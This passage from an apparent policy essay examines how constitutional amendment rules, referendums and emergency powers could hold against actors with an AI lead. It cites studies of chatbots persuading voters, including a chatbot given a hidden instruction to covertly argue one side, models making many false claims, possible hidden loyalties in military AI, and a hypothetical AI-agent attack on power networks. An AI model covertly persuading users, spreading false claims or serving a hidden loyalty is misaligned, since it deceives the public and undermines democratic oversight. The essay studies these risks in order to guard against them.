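| Small: rivals have comparable AI | Mostly hold | Fails if a simple majority can change the chamber or the electoral law | Holds |
| Large: rivals cannot match its offers or expose its pressure | Fail | Fails once it has the votes | Holds while it still needs people |
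| Decisive: it can govern and fight without them | No longer matter | No longer matters | Fails |

When the actor's AI lead is small, the level of the threshold matters. Moving from two thirds to three quarters raises the price of buying an amendment by about a third in Groseclose and Snyder's model, and a rival can still pay to defend the existing text. The most urgent repair is to make the rules on who votes as hard to change as whatever those votes protect, which leaves other provisions as flexible as before. The voting rules should be fair before anyone entrenches them, or the threshold will protect a distorted electoral system, as it did in Hungary.

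Raising the supermajority threshold is a weak defence against an actor with a large AI lead, because the actor can get the extra votes or, if it prefers the existing text, block amendments with fewer votes. Open voting, enforceable bribery laws and a press that the actor doesn't control matter more than the size of the threshold. Requiring an election between two votes on an amendment can still help, because the actor must win over a second set of members, but it helps less if the actor can also sway the voters. Soldiers and officials can also refuse to act on an amendment that is plainly invalid.

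Only limits on control of the AI itself could protect a constitution against an actor with a decisive lead, and those limits have to be in place before anyone gains one. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and the main parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within each country. Davidson and his colleagues propose that armies buy AI from several developers, so that hidden loyalties in one supplier's systems could not affect every unit. These proposals aim to keep any single actor from gaining a decisive lead.

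Dispersing powerful AI among more organisations creates more chances for one of them to misuse it, for example to design a weapon, and several suppliers can still collude or copy the same flaw. Dispersal also depends partly on law. A rule that no company may be the army's only supplier can itself be repealed, so it needs a supermajority threshold to protect it while such thresholds still work. The benefit of dispersal is that, as long as no one controls all the AI, the votes counted towards the threshold are more likely to be free.

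The order of these steps therefore matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power are feasible only before the rapid growth in AI capabilities begins. In the chamber of 300, a rule requiring several suppliers can pass while no supplier has 101 allies there, but once a supplier has that many, it can block the rule meant to restrain it.

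## Does ratification by referendum guard a constitution against mass persuasion or expose it?

An actor that needs 40 more votes in a parliament can bribe, blackmail or persuade 40 members. If the amendment also has to pass a referendum, the actor needs millions of votes, and the secret ballot stops it from checking whether a bribe worked. A referendum therefore makes bribery and blackmail much less useful and persuasion more useful. An AI chatbot can hold a separate conversation with each of several million voters, which nobody could do until recently.

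Constitutions add a popular vote mainly because legislators have a personal interest in some amendments, such as those that lengthen their terms. Voters sometimes refuse to let leaders stay in office longer. Bolivians rejected another term for Morales in 2016, although a court later let him run. In December 2007, 51% of Venezuelan voters rejected a package that would have let Chávez stand for re-election without limit. Fourteen months later, his narrower proposal passed with 55%.

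### Who can block a referendum?

Countries count the votes in different ways, and each way gives opponents a different route to blocking an amendment:

| Rule | Example | What blocks the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes cast | Ireland | Half the votes |
| 60% of votes cast | Florida | Just over 40% of the votes |
| Majority, with a minimum turnout | Romania, 30% of the electorate | Half the votes, or a boycott |
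| Majority, with yes votes from a share of the electorate | Denmark, 40% | Half the votes, or too few yes votes |
| Majority nationally and in most regions | Australia, four of six states | Half the votes nationally, or in each of three states |

A turnout quorum can make staying at home more effective than voting no. In 2018 opponents of a Romanian amendment on the definition of the family urged a boycott. The amendment failed because only about 21% of the electorate voted, although more than nine in ten voters supported it. Denmark instead requires yes votes from a minimum share of the electorate, which gives opponents no such reason to stay at home. But people who abstain out of indifference can still cause an amendment to fail. In 1939 about 92% of Danish voters approved a new constitution, but it failed because they made up only 44.5% of the electorate and the rule then required 45%.

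Requiring regional majorities protects small regions from large ones, but it also means a campaign can block an amendment by persuading fewer people. Australia's three least populous states have about a fifth of its voters, so a tenth of the country's voters, spread across those states, could in theory defeat any amendment. In 1977, 62% of Australians voted to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day, but the proposal failed because it won in only three of the six states.

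### Three points or thirteen

Suppose 47% of voters support an amendment. Under a simple majority rule, its supporters need to persuade just over three in every 100 voters to switch from no to yes. Under a 60% rule, they need to persuade 13 in every 100, and opponents can block the amendment with just over 40% of the vote.

| Support before the campaign | Simple majority | 60% rule |
|---|---|---|
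| 47% | Supporters must gain just over 3 points | Supporters must gain 13 |
| 53% | Opponents must gain 3 | Supporters must gain 7 |
| 62% | Opponents must gain 12 | Opponents must gain just over 2 |

Requiring 60% approval in a referendum makes it harder to pass a bad amendment by persuading voters, but easier to block a good one. If 62% of voters support a limit on government surveillance, an agency that opposes the limit has to change the minds of about two voters in every 100 to defeat it, compared with about 12 under a simple majority rule.

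In November 2024 about 57% of Florida's voters supported an amendment to protect abortion rights, but it failed because Florida requires 60%. On the same day Missouri, which requires only a simple majority, adopted a similar amendment with just under 52%. Florida's voters had adopted the 60% rule in 2006 with about 58% of the vote, less than the rule now requires.

### How far can a chatbot move an opinion?

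The largest study so far is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model argued for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, in the average condition, moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start.

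About two fifths of the persuasive effect of talking to one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later. The models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the most persuasive settings also produced more false ones. In the most persuasive combination of settings, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

These results suggest that in a referendum, a poorer campaign could argue almost as well as a rival with better AI, provided it could reach the voters. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points of persuasion, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one. Training a small, freely available model to choose persuasive replies made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so greater capability may now make a larger or smaller difference.

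*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before real elections. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved two or three points towards its candidate on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). In Canada and Poland, people who had talked to chatbots on opposite sides gave ratings about ten points apart.

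The test closest to a constitutional referendum involved about 500 people and a 2024 Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise some psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents who talked with a chatbot in favour of the measure were 14.8 points more supportive afterwards than a control group, while strong supporters who talked with one against it were 5.6 points less supportive. Among people with milder views, support was 22.7 points higher after a conversation with the "yes" chatbot than after one with the "no" chatbot. These effects were much larger than those for presidential candidates, possibly because people have usually thought less about a ballot measure, and most constitutional amendments would be closer to the ballot measure in that respect.

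AI also has a persuasive advantage over people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models against 56 elite competitive debaters, including four former world champions. Although the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes, the AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. It lost this advantage when it had to write as slowly and briefly as a person. A campaign's skilled volunteers could therefore match an AI with those limits in a single conversation, but they could not hold a million conversations at once.

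### From an opinion to a vote

A change in average support on a rating scale does not show how many votes would change in a referendum. Suppose ten people who rate an amendment at 10 out of 100 all move to 25. Their average support rises by 15 points, but all ten still vote no. If ten others move from 45 to 55, their average rises by only ten points, but all ten votes change. Lin and colleagues asked Americans how they would vote that day and found that pro-Harris conversations had raised her share by 2.1 points and pro-Trump conversations had raised his by 1.4.

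The participants in these studies also agreed to spend several minutes reading political arguments, and most were paid to do so. In a real campaign, voters could stop reading, and the other side would be trying to reach them too.

A rating scale can also miss part of the effect of persuasion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed opinions the most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause.

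A campaign could therefore win a referendum without changing anyone's mind. If 47% of the electorate supports an amendment, 53% opposes it and 60% of each group votes, the amendment loses. If supporters' turnout rises to 68% while opponents' stays at 60%, it wins with just over half the votes. Under a rule requiring 60% of the vote, it would fail even if every supporter voted, because it would get only 59.6%. Signing a petition takes less effort than voting, though, and nobody knows whether a chatbot could raise turnout by eight points.

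### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A company or government that runs a popular chatbot could try to influence its users without telling them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in August and September 2026. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, one group's chatbot received a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Two other groups kept the ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

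The researchers treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. One open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 1 point, which could be chance.

Hidden persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to attempt it. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added features that steered users towards economic topics. When basic income did come up, the chatbot typically devoted about 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

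This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot could not quietly decide a referendum, but it does not rule that out when the vote is close. The 95% confidence interval for hidden persuasion runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. That includes the three points an amendment at 47% needs under a simple majority, but falls far short of the 13 it would need under a 60% threshold. The instruction was also deliberately mild. A company could train its model to persuade, or add partisan sources to the model's searches. A company with no serious competitor would have less reason to worry about annoying its users.

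Open persuasion has a much larger effect on each person, but the campaign has to get people to talk. If each conversation gains 21 points, the campaign would have to talk with about one seventh of all voters, all of them opponents, to gain three points overall. To gain 13, it would have to talk with about 62% of all voters, which is impossible if only 53% are opponents. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, weeks before a national election.

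### Advertisements made with AI

A campaign can also use AI to make advertisements, which reach people who would never choose to discuss politics with a chatbot. But these are still advertisements, and Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. AI does make advertising cheaper and quicker to produce, which helps a campaign that can pay to show people more of it, and that could change the result of a referendum decided by half a point.

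The political scientist Felix Simon thinks AI is unlikely to have much effect on election results in the near future. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, he worries more that it will slowly erode trust in institutions. A referendum settles a constitutional dispute only if the losing side believes the campaign and the count were fair. If many people think chatbots misled voters, they may reject the result even if chatbots changed very few votes.

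### Voters choose their own thresholds

On 3 November 2026, South Dakota voters rejected a rule that would have required constitutional initiatives to win 60% of the vote, as Winger (2026) reports in *South Dakota Voters Defeat Ballot Measure*. North Dakota voters rejected a similar rule the same day.

Supporters of supermajority rules argue that a constitution should change only with broad agreement, and that a bare majority on one day may owe too much to whoever spent the most. Opponents reply that the rules let a minority overrule the majority and mostly protect the legislators who propose them. A 60% threshold would have been hard to meet in South Dakota, where no ballot measure had passed 60% in five years, according to DeCock (2026), in *Fact brief: Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*. The last to do so legalised medical marijuana in 2020, with 70%.

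Ohio's voters had faced the same choice in August 2023, when 57% of them rejected a 60% threshold for constitutional amendments. Three months later they adopted an abortion rights amendment with just under 57%, which the threshold would have blocked. Both sides had known in August that the abortion vote was coming. People often judge a threshold by the next measure it would affect, so a threshold for AI amendments would be easier to agree on before anyone knows whom it will help.

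Missouri's voters instead restricted their legislators. Amendment 6, which they adopted in November 2026, requires 80% of both houses before legislators can propose changing or repealing a citizen-initiated measure. *Missouri Voters Just Made It Much Harder for Lawmakers to Overturn Citizen-Led Initiatives* (Kohler, 2026) describes the winning margin as "decisive". Legislators had resisted a voter-approved expansion of public health insurance, repealed sick leave protections and tried to reverse the 2024 abortion amendment.

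If Missouri calculates the 80% from all members, a change needs votes from 131 of 163 representatives and 28 of 34 senators, so seven senators can block it. This would strongly protect a citizens' amendment restricting AI surveillance, but it would also protect a badly drafted definition of AI unless citizens collected signatures to correct it themselves.

### Kazakhstan's 31 days

Kazakhstan adopted a new constitution in 2026, and nothing in the reports about it suggests that the government needed persuasive AI. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed a single-chamber parliament in September 2025, partly to prepare the country for what IPA CIS's *Republican Referendum on Adoption of Country's new Constitution to be Held* (2026) calls "the era of artificial intelligence". The project grew into a rewrite of more than 80% of the constitution. A commission began work on 21 January 2026 and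 published a first draft on 30 January and the final text on 12 February. Voters approved it on 15 March, 31 days after the final text appeared, by an official 87% on a turnout of 73%.

FIDH's *Kazakhstan* (2026), a statement by an international human rights federation, describes the campaign. Police detained an activist just before a press conference on the reform. A court jailed a man for 15 days over critical social media posts. A news agency's website became unreachable through several internet providers soon after it published a critical article. Voters had to accept or reject the whole text with a single answer, so nobody could support its protection of digital rights while opposing the president's new powers.

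The official figures would have satisfied every rule in the first table that depends on national totals. Yes votes came to about 64% of the electorate, well above Denmark's 40% threshold. A 60% rule would have blocked Venezuela's 2009 amendment but not this one.

The official turnout figures may be wrong. Observers counted a turnout of 30.7% at the polling stations they watched, while officials reported 52.5% for the same stations. If officials had exaggerated by the same proportion everywhere, the true national turnout would have been about 43%, too low for a 50% quorum. This is only an illustration, because observers could not watch a random sample of stations, but it shows that whether a quorum is met depends on who counts the ballots. The authorities also put an activist under house arrest for calling for a boycott, the tactic that had worked in Romania.

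In future, only a referendum can amend Kazakhstan's constitution. According to Chatham House's *Kazakhstan referendum* (2026), President Tokayev says this will stop "certain political groups" from changing it. Where a president controls the timetable, the question, the police and most of the media, a compulsory referendum does little to restrain him. It mainly prevents a future parliament from reversing his changes without a referendum.

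### Time for the effect to fade

The Kazakh timetable gave critics a month to read a whole constitution, organise and reply. A minimum campaign of, say, six months between the final text and the vote would give them more time to do this, and journalists more time to find out who was paying for the campaigning.

It would also let some persuasion wear off. In the 2026 contest between AI and debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had practically vanished. Suppose a campaign holds an open conversation with one fifth of all voters, all of them opponents, and each conversation is as effective as the one that moved the basic income vote by 21 points. If the effect on votes fades as the effect on opinions did, an amendment that starts at 47% would do as follows:

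| Time between conversation and vote | Share of the effect left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 51.2% |
| One month | About 40% | 48.7% |
| Five to ten months | About 15% | 47.6% |

A campaign that uses chatbots to persuade voters can hold its conversations in the last week before the referendum. A long campaign period does not prevent this, and a ban on political chatbots just before the vote would be hard to enforce. Requiring a second vote is a better defence, because the campaign would have to pay for its conversations again and avoid being exposed between the two votes.

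Nevada requires constitutional amendments proposed by citizens to pass at two general elections in a row. In 2022 about 53% of its voters approved ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. In 2024 about 53% rejected it, so the amendment failed. Whether or not persuasion explains the reversal, a second vote two years later can stop an amendment whose small majority depended on the mood or advertising of one autumn.

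Requiring two votes also gives opponents of an amendment two chances to block it. A company that wanted to defeat an inspection requirement would have to win only one vote, and could spend its money on whichever looked closer. The wait between votes might also leave an amendment about AI out of date before it took effect. A second vote makes most sense for amendments that remove a protection. Drafters should also require a delay after a defeat, since Chávez lost one referendum and won another only 14 months later.

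### What Ireland's assemblies add

Ireland puts every amendment to a referendum, and before several of them it has asked a citizens' assembly to study the question. The members of such an assembly are mostly or entirely chosen at random to reflect the population. They hear experts and advocates, discuss the question and vote on recommendations. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 citizens and a judge as chair. It held five weekends of hearings from November 2016 to April 2017, and 64% of the members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. In May 2018, 66% of voters in the referendum voted to remove the constitutional ban.

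A citizens' assembly gives busy voters a summary from people like themselves who have no political career to protect. An outside actor cannot easily place allies in an assembly drawn by lot, as long as the draw is honest. But after the draw, the actor has only 99 people to influence instead of several million, and those people might all consult the same chatbot. Publishing the evidence members receive and limiting their private contact with lobbyists would help.

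Voters do not always follow a citizens' assembly. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on the family and on care, with 68% and 74% voting no, after the government had departed from the wording recommended by the country's assembly on gender equality. In British Columbia in 2005, a new electoral system designed by 160 randomly chosen citizens won almost 58% of the vote but failed because the province required 60%.

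Ireland has another safeguard that Florida and Kazakhstan lack. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1995, the government may not spend public money to promote one side of a referendum. In Florida, a state agency ran a website and advertisements against the 2024 abortion amendment, which fell short by less than three points.

### Labels, audits and the supplier of the chatbot

The simplest disclosure rule is a label that tells voters when they are reading AI-generated text or talking to an AI. It would help against impersonation, but probably not much against persuasion. The voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and it often succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Their own participants were also bad at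 recognising false claims.

Rules on the suppliers of AI look more useful. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both campaigns use the same few models, the companies that build them gain power by deciding what the models will argue. The danger is greatest when the referendum is about those companies, because the leading chatbot could give one side weaker help, much as a single supplier could slant its summaries for convention delegates.

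Independent testers could find hidden persuasion by asking the chatbot to argue both sides of the referendum question many times and comparing the answers. Velez and colleagues recommend audits because hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot tells its users. Testing has to begin before the campaign so that testers can spot a change. It also has to include the version ordinary users get, with their stored history, because a company could give testers a less biased one.

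An electoral commission would be the natural body to run these tests and publish the results before the vote. It would need the same protection as the courts. Under Kazakhstan's new constitution, the president chooses the members of the Central Election Commission with parliament's approval, so the people running the tests would owe their jobs to the person most likely to have written the question.

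## How can emergency powers bypass the amendment rule?

Second votes, long campaigns and citizens' assemblies take months, and a government facing a crisis has a reason not to wait. Most constitutions let it act faster under emergency powers, which give the executive extra authority for a limited time. If the emergency lasts for years, the temporary measures determine what the government may do, and the constitution has changed in practice without anyone meeting the amendment threshold.

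*The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) reports that nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. It counts 137 countries that declared at least one emergency between the mid-1980s and the mid-2010s, and 99 governments that did so in spring 2020 alone, during the first wave of Covid-19.

### Suspending rights, ruling by decree and amending the text

A government can use an emergency to suspend rights. Legislationline's English text of the *Constitution of the Republic of Lithuania* (1992) lists the articles whose rights the state may temporarily limit. Legislationline's *Constitution of the Republic of Estonia* (1992) instead lists the rights that the state may not limit. Estonia also holds no parliamentary elections during an emergency, so a long emergency would keep the same members in office.

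When the cabinet rules by decree, it makes rules that would normally need an act of parliament. Decrees and any suspension of rights should end with the emergency. But if the government amends the constitution during the emergency, the new text stays in force afterwards, even though people may have been unable to protest or debate it properly.

### Hungary, 2020 to 2026

Hungary's government did all three. On 11 March 2020 it declared a "state of danger", one of the emergency regimes in the constitution, because of Covid-19. Emergency decrees normally lapsed after 15 days unless parliament let the government extend them. Parliament, where Viktor Orbán's party had a two-thirds majority, gave this permission for every decree, including those the government had not yet written. The government ended the emergency in June and declared another in November.

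On the night of 10 November 2020, during a lockdown, Hungary's government submitted the Ninth Amendment to the constitution. Parliament passed it five weeks later by 134 votes to 45. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, objected in its *Opinion on the Constitutional Amendments Adopted by the Hungarian Parliament* (2021) that the government had held no public consultation, offered only three pages of explanation and banned demonstrations. Much of the amendment concerned marriage, children and public foundations. It also rewrote the emergency chapter, which abolished a defence council that included the leaders of the parliamentary groups and gave its powers to the government.

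By early 2022 the government had lifted most pandemic restrictions, but it kept the state of emergency in force and used its emergency powers to issue decrees about the war in Ukraine. On 24 May, three months after the war began, parliament passed the Tenth Amendment by 136 votes to 36, according to The Budapest Times' *Parliament approves 10th amendment to constitution*. The amendment allowed the government to declare a state of danger because of a war in a neighbouring country, and the government did so the same day. Human Rights Watch (2022) noted that there had again been no public consultation.

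*Government by Decree* (Horváth, 2026) counted 1,081 emergency decrees up to the end of 2024, about a third of all government decrees in that period. They overrode more than 200 laws for varying lengths of time, and more than 100 of them had no visible connection to the pandemic or the war. In February 2026 the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, warned that the government could use decrees to take disputes away from the courts.

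The emergency ended on 14 May 2026, a month after Orbán lost the election. His successor, Magyar, called this a return to normality (Horvath and Blackburn, 2026). But on 9 May parliament had passed a law that turned emergency decrees into permanent legislation. According to Daily News Hungary, the law kept price caps on fuel and payment relief for some farmers, among other measures. *Permanent Emergency* describes a similar move in France in 2017, when parliament wrote several emergency powers, including restrictions on people's movements without a warrant, into ordinary law just before they expired.

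Orbán's party had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so it did not need an emergency to get around that rule. The emergency let it avoid parliamentary debate and amend the text while opponents could not demonstrate. A government without two thirds of the seats would gain more from emergency rule, because it might achieve by decree what it could not pass as an amendment.

### Banning amendments during an emergency

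Some constitutions forbid amendments during an emergency. The Venice Commission's 2017 *Opinion on the Amendments to the Constitution* of Turkey lists 12 of them. The wording varies:

| Provision | Effect during an emergency |
|---|---|
| Spain, Article 169 | Nobody may begin an amendment |
| Lithuania, Article 147 | Nobody may amend the constitution |
| Ukraine, Article 157 | Nobody may amend the constitution |
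| Poland, Article 228 | Nobody may change the constitution or the election laws |

Spain's article, read literally, would let parliament finish an amendment it began before the emergency. Poland's is the strongest of the four because it also bars changes to election laws, which a government could use to entrench itself. Turkey had no ban on amending its constitution during an emergency. Its parliament approved the change to a presidential system in January 2017 and voters ratified it that April, both during the emergency that followed the failed coup of July 2016.

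Any of these bans would have blocked both Hungarian amendments while the state of danger lasted. But the government could have lifted the emergency for the three weeks it needed in May 2022 and then declared a new one. A ban therefore makes a government give up its emergency powers while it passes an amendment, but doesn't restrict its use of decrees during the emergency.

Bans on amendments during emergencies can also block changes unrelated to the crisis. Brazil's constitution forbids amendments while the federal government is intervening in a state. When President Michel Temer intervened in Rio de Janeiro in February 2018 by putting the army in charge of security, Congress could not vote on his pension amendment, which was already short of votes. An actor that benefits from a gap in the constitution could prolong an emergency to block an amendment that would close the gap.

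### Ackerman's escalator

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed making each renewal of an emergency harder than the last. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, calls this a "supermajoritarian escalator". In a parliament of 300 members it would work as follows:

| Stage | How long it lasts | Votes needed | Blocking minority |
|---|---|---|---|
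| Executive acts alone | 1 week, or 2 if parliament is not sitting | None | None |
| First vote, simple majority | 2 to 3 months | 151 | 150 |
| Second vote, 60% | 2 months | 180 | 121 |
| Third vote, 70% | 2 months | 210 | 91 |
| Later votes, 80% | 2 months each | 240 | 61 |

A party with 160 seats can win the first vote alone. It needs 20 votes from other parties to win the second, 50 to win the third and 80 to win each later vote. The fourth vote comes within six to eight months.

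Ackerman expects the escalator to change how people behave even before a vote fails. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes has a reason to use the powers cautiously. Legislators who vote yes while the public is frightened can later vote no without looking weak. He admits the escalator also gives the executive a stronger motive to hide its mistakes, so he would give opposition members control of the committees that oversee the emergency.

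In Hungary, the escalator would have ended the war emergency much sooner, though perhaps not permanently. Orbán's party had 135 of 199 seats, enough for 60% (120) but five short of 70% (140). The emergency took effect on 25 May 2022 and would have needed 70% by about 1 November 2022, so it would have ended then unless another party had supplied five votes. Hungary's own rule has required two thirds for an extension since November 2022, which let the party renew the emergency alone until 2026.

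Ackerman would also lower the threshold for declaring a new emergency by one step every two months after the last one ends. By January 2023, Orbán's party could therefore have declared another emergency with its own votes alone. If the escalator had then resumed at 60%, Hungary could have spent about half its time under emergency rule.

### South Africa's section 37

South Africa's constitution has a shorter version of the escalator. Under section 37, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of all members (201 of 400), every later one needs 60% (240), and no extension can last longer than three months. The Assembly must hold a public debate before each extension, and courts can rule on whether the emergency is valid.

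When Covid-19 arrived, the government used an ordinary statute instead, the Disaster Management Act. The Act let a minister renew a "state of disaster" month by month without a vote in the Assembly, and the government kept it in place from March 2020 to April 2022. Under section 37, the African National Congress, which had 230 seats, would have needed ten votes from other parties to extend a state of emergency a second time. The Act did not let the government suspend rights as section 37 does, but it allowed a strict lockdown. A demanding emergency clause is of limited use if a looser law grants many of the same powers.

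### Do generous powers do more harm?

Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index that scores emergency constitutions on six features. In *Emergencies* (2022), they then examined how countries coped with natural disasters. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected this and think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. They also found that basic rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

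These results are correlations, and a country with weak institutions may both give its president generous powers and handle floods badly. The results also concern what happens after a disaster, so they do not establish whether governments with generous powers declare emergencies more often. But they are evidence against the common assumption that a stronger executive saves more lives.

### Six hours in Seoul

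At about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. He accused the opposition, which held 192 of the 300 seats in the National Assembly, of paralysing the state. A military decree then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's own. Article 77 of the constitution allows special measures on warrants, speech, the press, the government and the courts, but not on the legislature. It also requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demands it.

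Police blocked the Assembly's gates, and special forces arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Members climbed over the fences while their staff piled furniture against the doors. At about 1 am the 190 members who had reached the chamber, 18 of them from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The motion needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if the police had kept another 40 members out. Yoon complied at about 4:30 am.

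The Assembly impeached him on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than the required two thirds. A first attempt a week earlier had failed because most of his party stayed away. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office.

The Assembly's veto worked partly because the opposition had a majority. In Hungary, where the government controlled parliament, the same rule would have achieved nothing. The rule was also easy to apply, since the 190 votes clearly exceeded the 151 required. The troops began to leave soon after the vote.

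The outcome also depended on people who refused orders or carried them out slowly. One officer delayed clearance for the helicopters by about 40 minutes. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber, which his soldiers did not do. A colonel told reinforcements to stop before they crossed the bridge to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court attributed the quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively.

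The Assembly changed the martial law statute in July 2025 to keep soldiers and police out of its building unless the speaker agrees. Amending the constitution has taken longer, and the 1987 text was still in force almost two years after martial law. *Ruling party revives push to revise constitution* (Son, 2026) reports that the ruling party set up a task force on amendment in September 2026, two days after President Lee Jae Myung said he did not intend to seek a second term. In November the speaker, Cho Jeong-sik, announced that the Assembly would lead the revision, according to *National Assembly to lead constitutional revision, speaker says* (Park, 2026). Cho considers 2027 a good time to discuss it because the country has no national elections that year.

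Opposition members suspected that the revision was meant to let Lee run again. Cho answered that Article 128 prevents this, according to Prokerala's *South Korea's National Assembly speaker vows push for constitutional revision* (2026). Under that article, an amendment that lengthens the president's term or allows re-election does not apply to the president in office when it is proposed. This rule reduces an incumbent's motive to rewrite the constitution without making amendment harder for everyone else.

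### An AI crisis that lasts four days

Ackerman designed his rules for terrorism, and the scenarios below are hypothetical. In the first, AI agents start breaking into hospital, bank and power networks on a Monday, and by Thursday several cities have no electricity. The government wants to order data centres to disconnect the systems running the attack, but no existing law clearly allows this. Even Germany's rapid amendment of March 2025 took eight days, so a constitutional amendment would come too late.

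Ackerman's rules would let the executive act immediately but require parliament to vote within a week. In his view, the executive should act alone only until the legislature can meet and consider the matter. South Korea's Assembly voted less than three hours after the declaration, at night and with soldiers in the building. By Ackerman's test, a country with a well-prepared parliament might allow a day or two instead of a week.

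The argument for preparing such a power in advance is that governments will act in a crisis whether or not the constitution provides for it. Ackerman argues that no democratic government can keep popular support unless it acts effectively to calm a panic and prevent a second attack. South Africa's government used a statute with fewer checks than section 37. A clause drafted before a crisis could limit the power to disconnecting AI systems and add Ackerman's escalator, South Africa's court review and Poland's ban on changing the constitution or election laws during an emergency.

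Some legal scholars would rather have no special regime for emergencies. Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet suggest that officials facing an extreme threat should break the law openly and then ask the public to approve what they did. Ackerman replies that officials who treat breaking the law as a virtue may stir up more fear to keep their power. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, also oppose Ackerman's plan for a separate emergency constitution.

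### The easiest route to capture?

In the second scenario, the president is the attacker. He announces that a hostile AI system has entered the country's networks and that the evidence is too sensitive to publish. He then uses the emergency power to disconnect two AI companies that refuse to work for him, along with the messaging services that opposition members use, but leaves the government's own systems on. Within an hour he has gained a large AI advantage over his rivals, apparently without breaking the law.

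The narrow wording would not protect anyone here, because it allows what the president wants to do, which is disconnect AI systems. Few people outside the government could check his claim, whereas most Koreans could see that their country was not at war. The power could also spread to new uses. Hungary's government added a new ground for an emergency when the old one was becoming hard to justify, and it issued more than 100 decrees unrelated to either crisis.

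Yoon needed hundreds of soldiers and police, and many of them hesitated. The president in the scenario might need only a few network engineers, or none if AI systems carry out the order. Ackerman's escalator would still require a vote within a week, but if the president's lead grew quickly enough, by then he might be able to ignore the result.

Much therefore depends on who can declare the emergency. In the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask the two consuls, who were the chief executives, to appoint a dictator for up to six months, but a consul could not appoint himself. Ackerman reports that Rome had about 90 dictators in 300 years and that none overstayed his term. He rejects the model for modern countries because it would replace an experienced leader in the middle of a crisis. That objection is weaker for a power that covers only AI systems, since the president would keep every other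 function while someone else decided whether to declare the emergency.

Such a rule would make the second scenario harder to carry out, but it would slow the response in the first if the person who had to decide was unreachable or under the attacker's influence. Parliament would still need a way to end the emergency. South Korea's legislators learned about martial law from television and their phones, and they reached the chamber because they could travel across Seoul. If an emergency order can shut down the networks legislators use, many may not hear about the vote in time.
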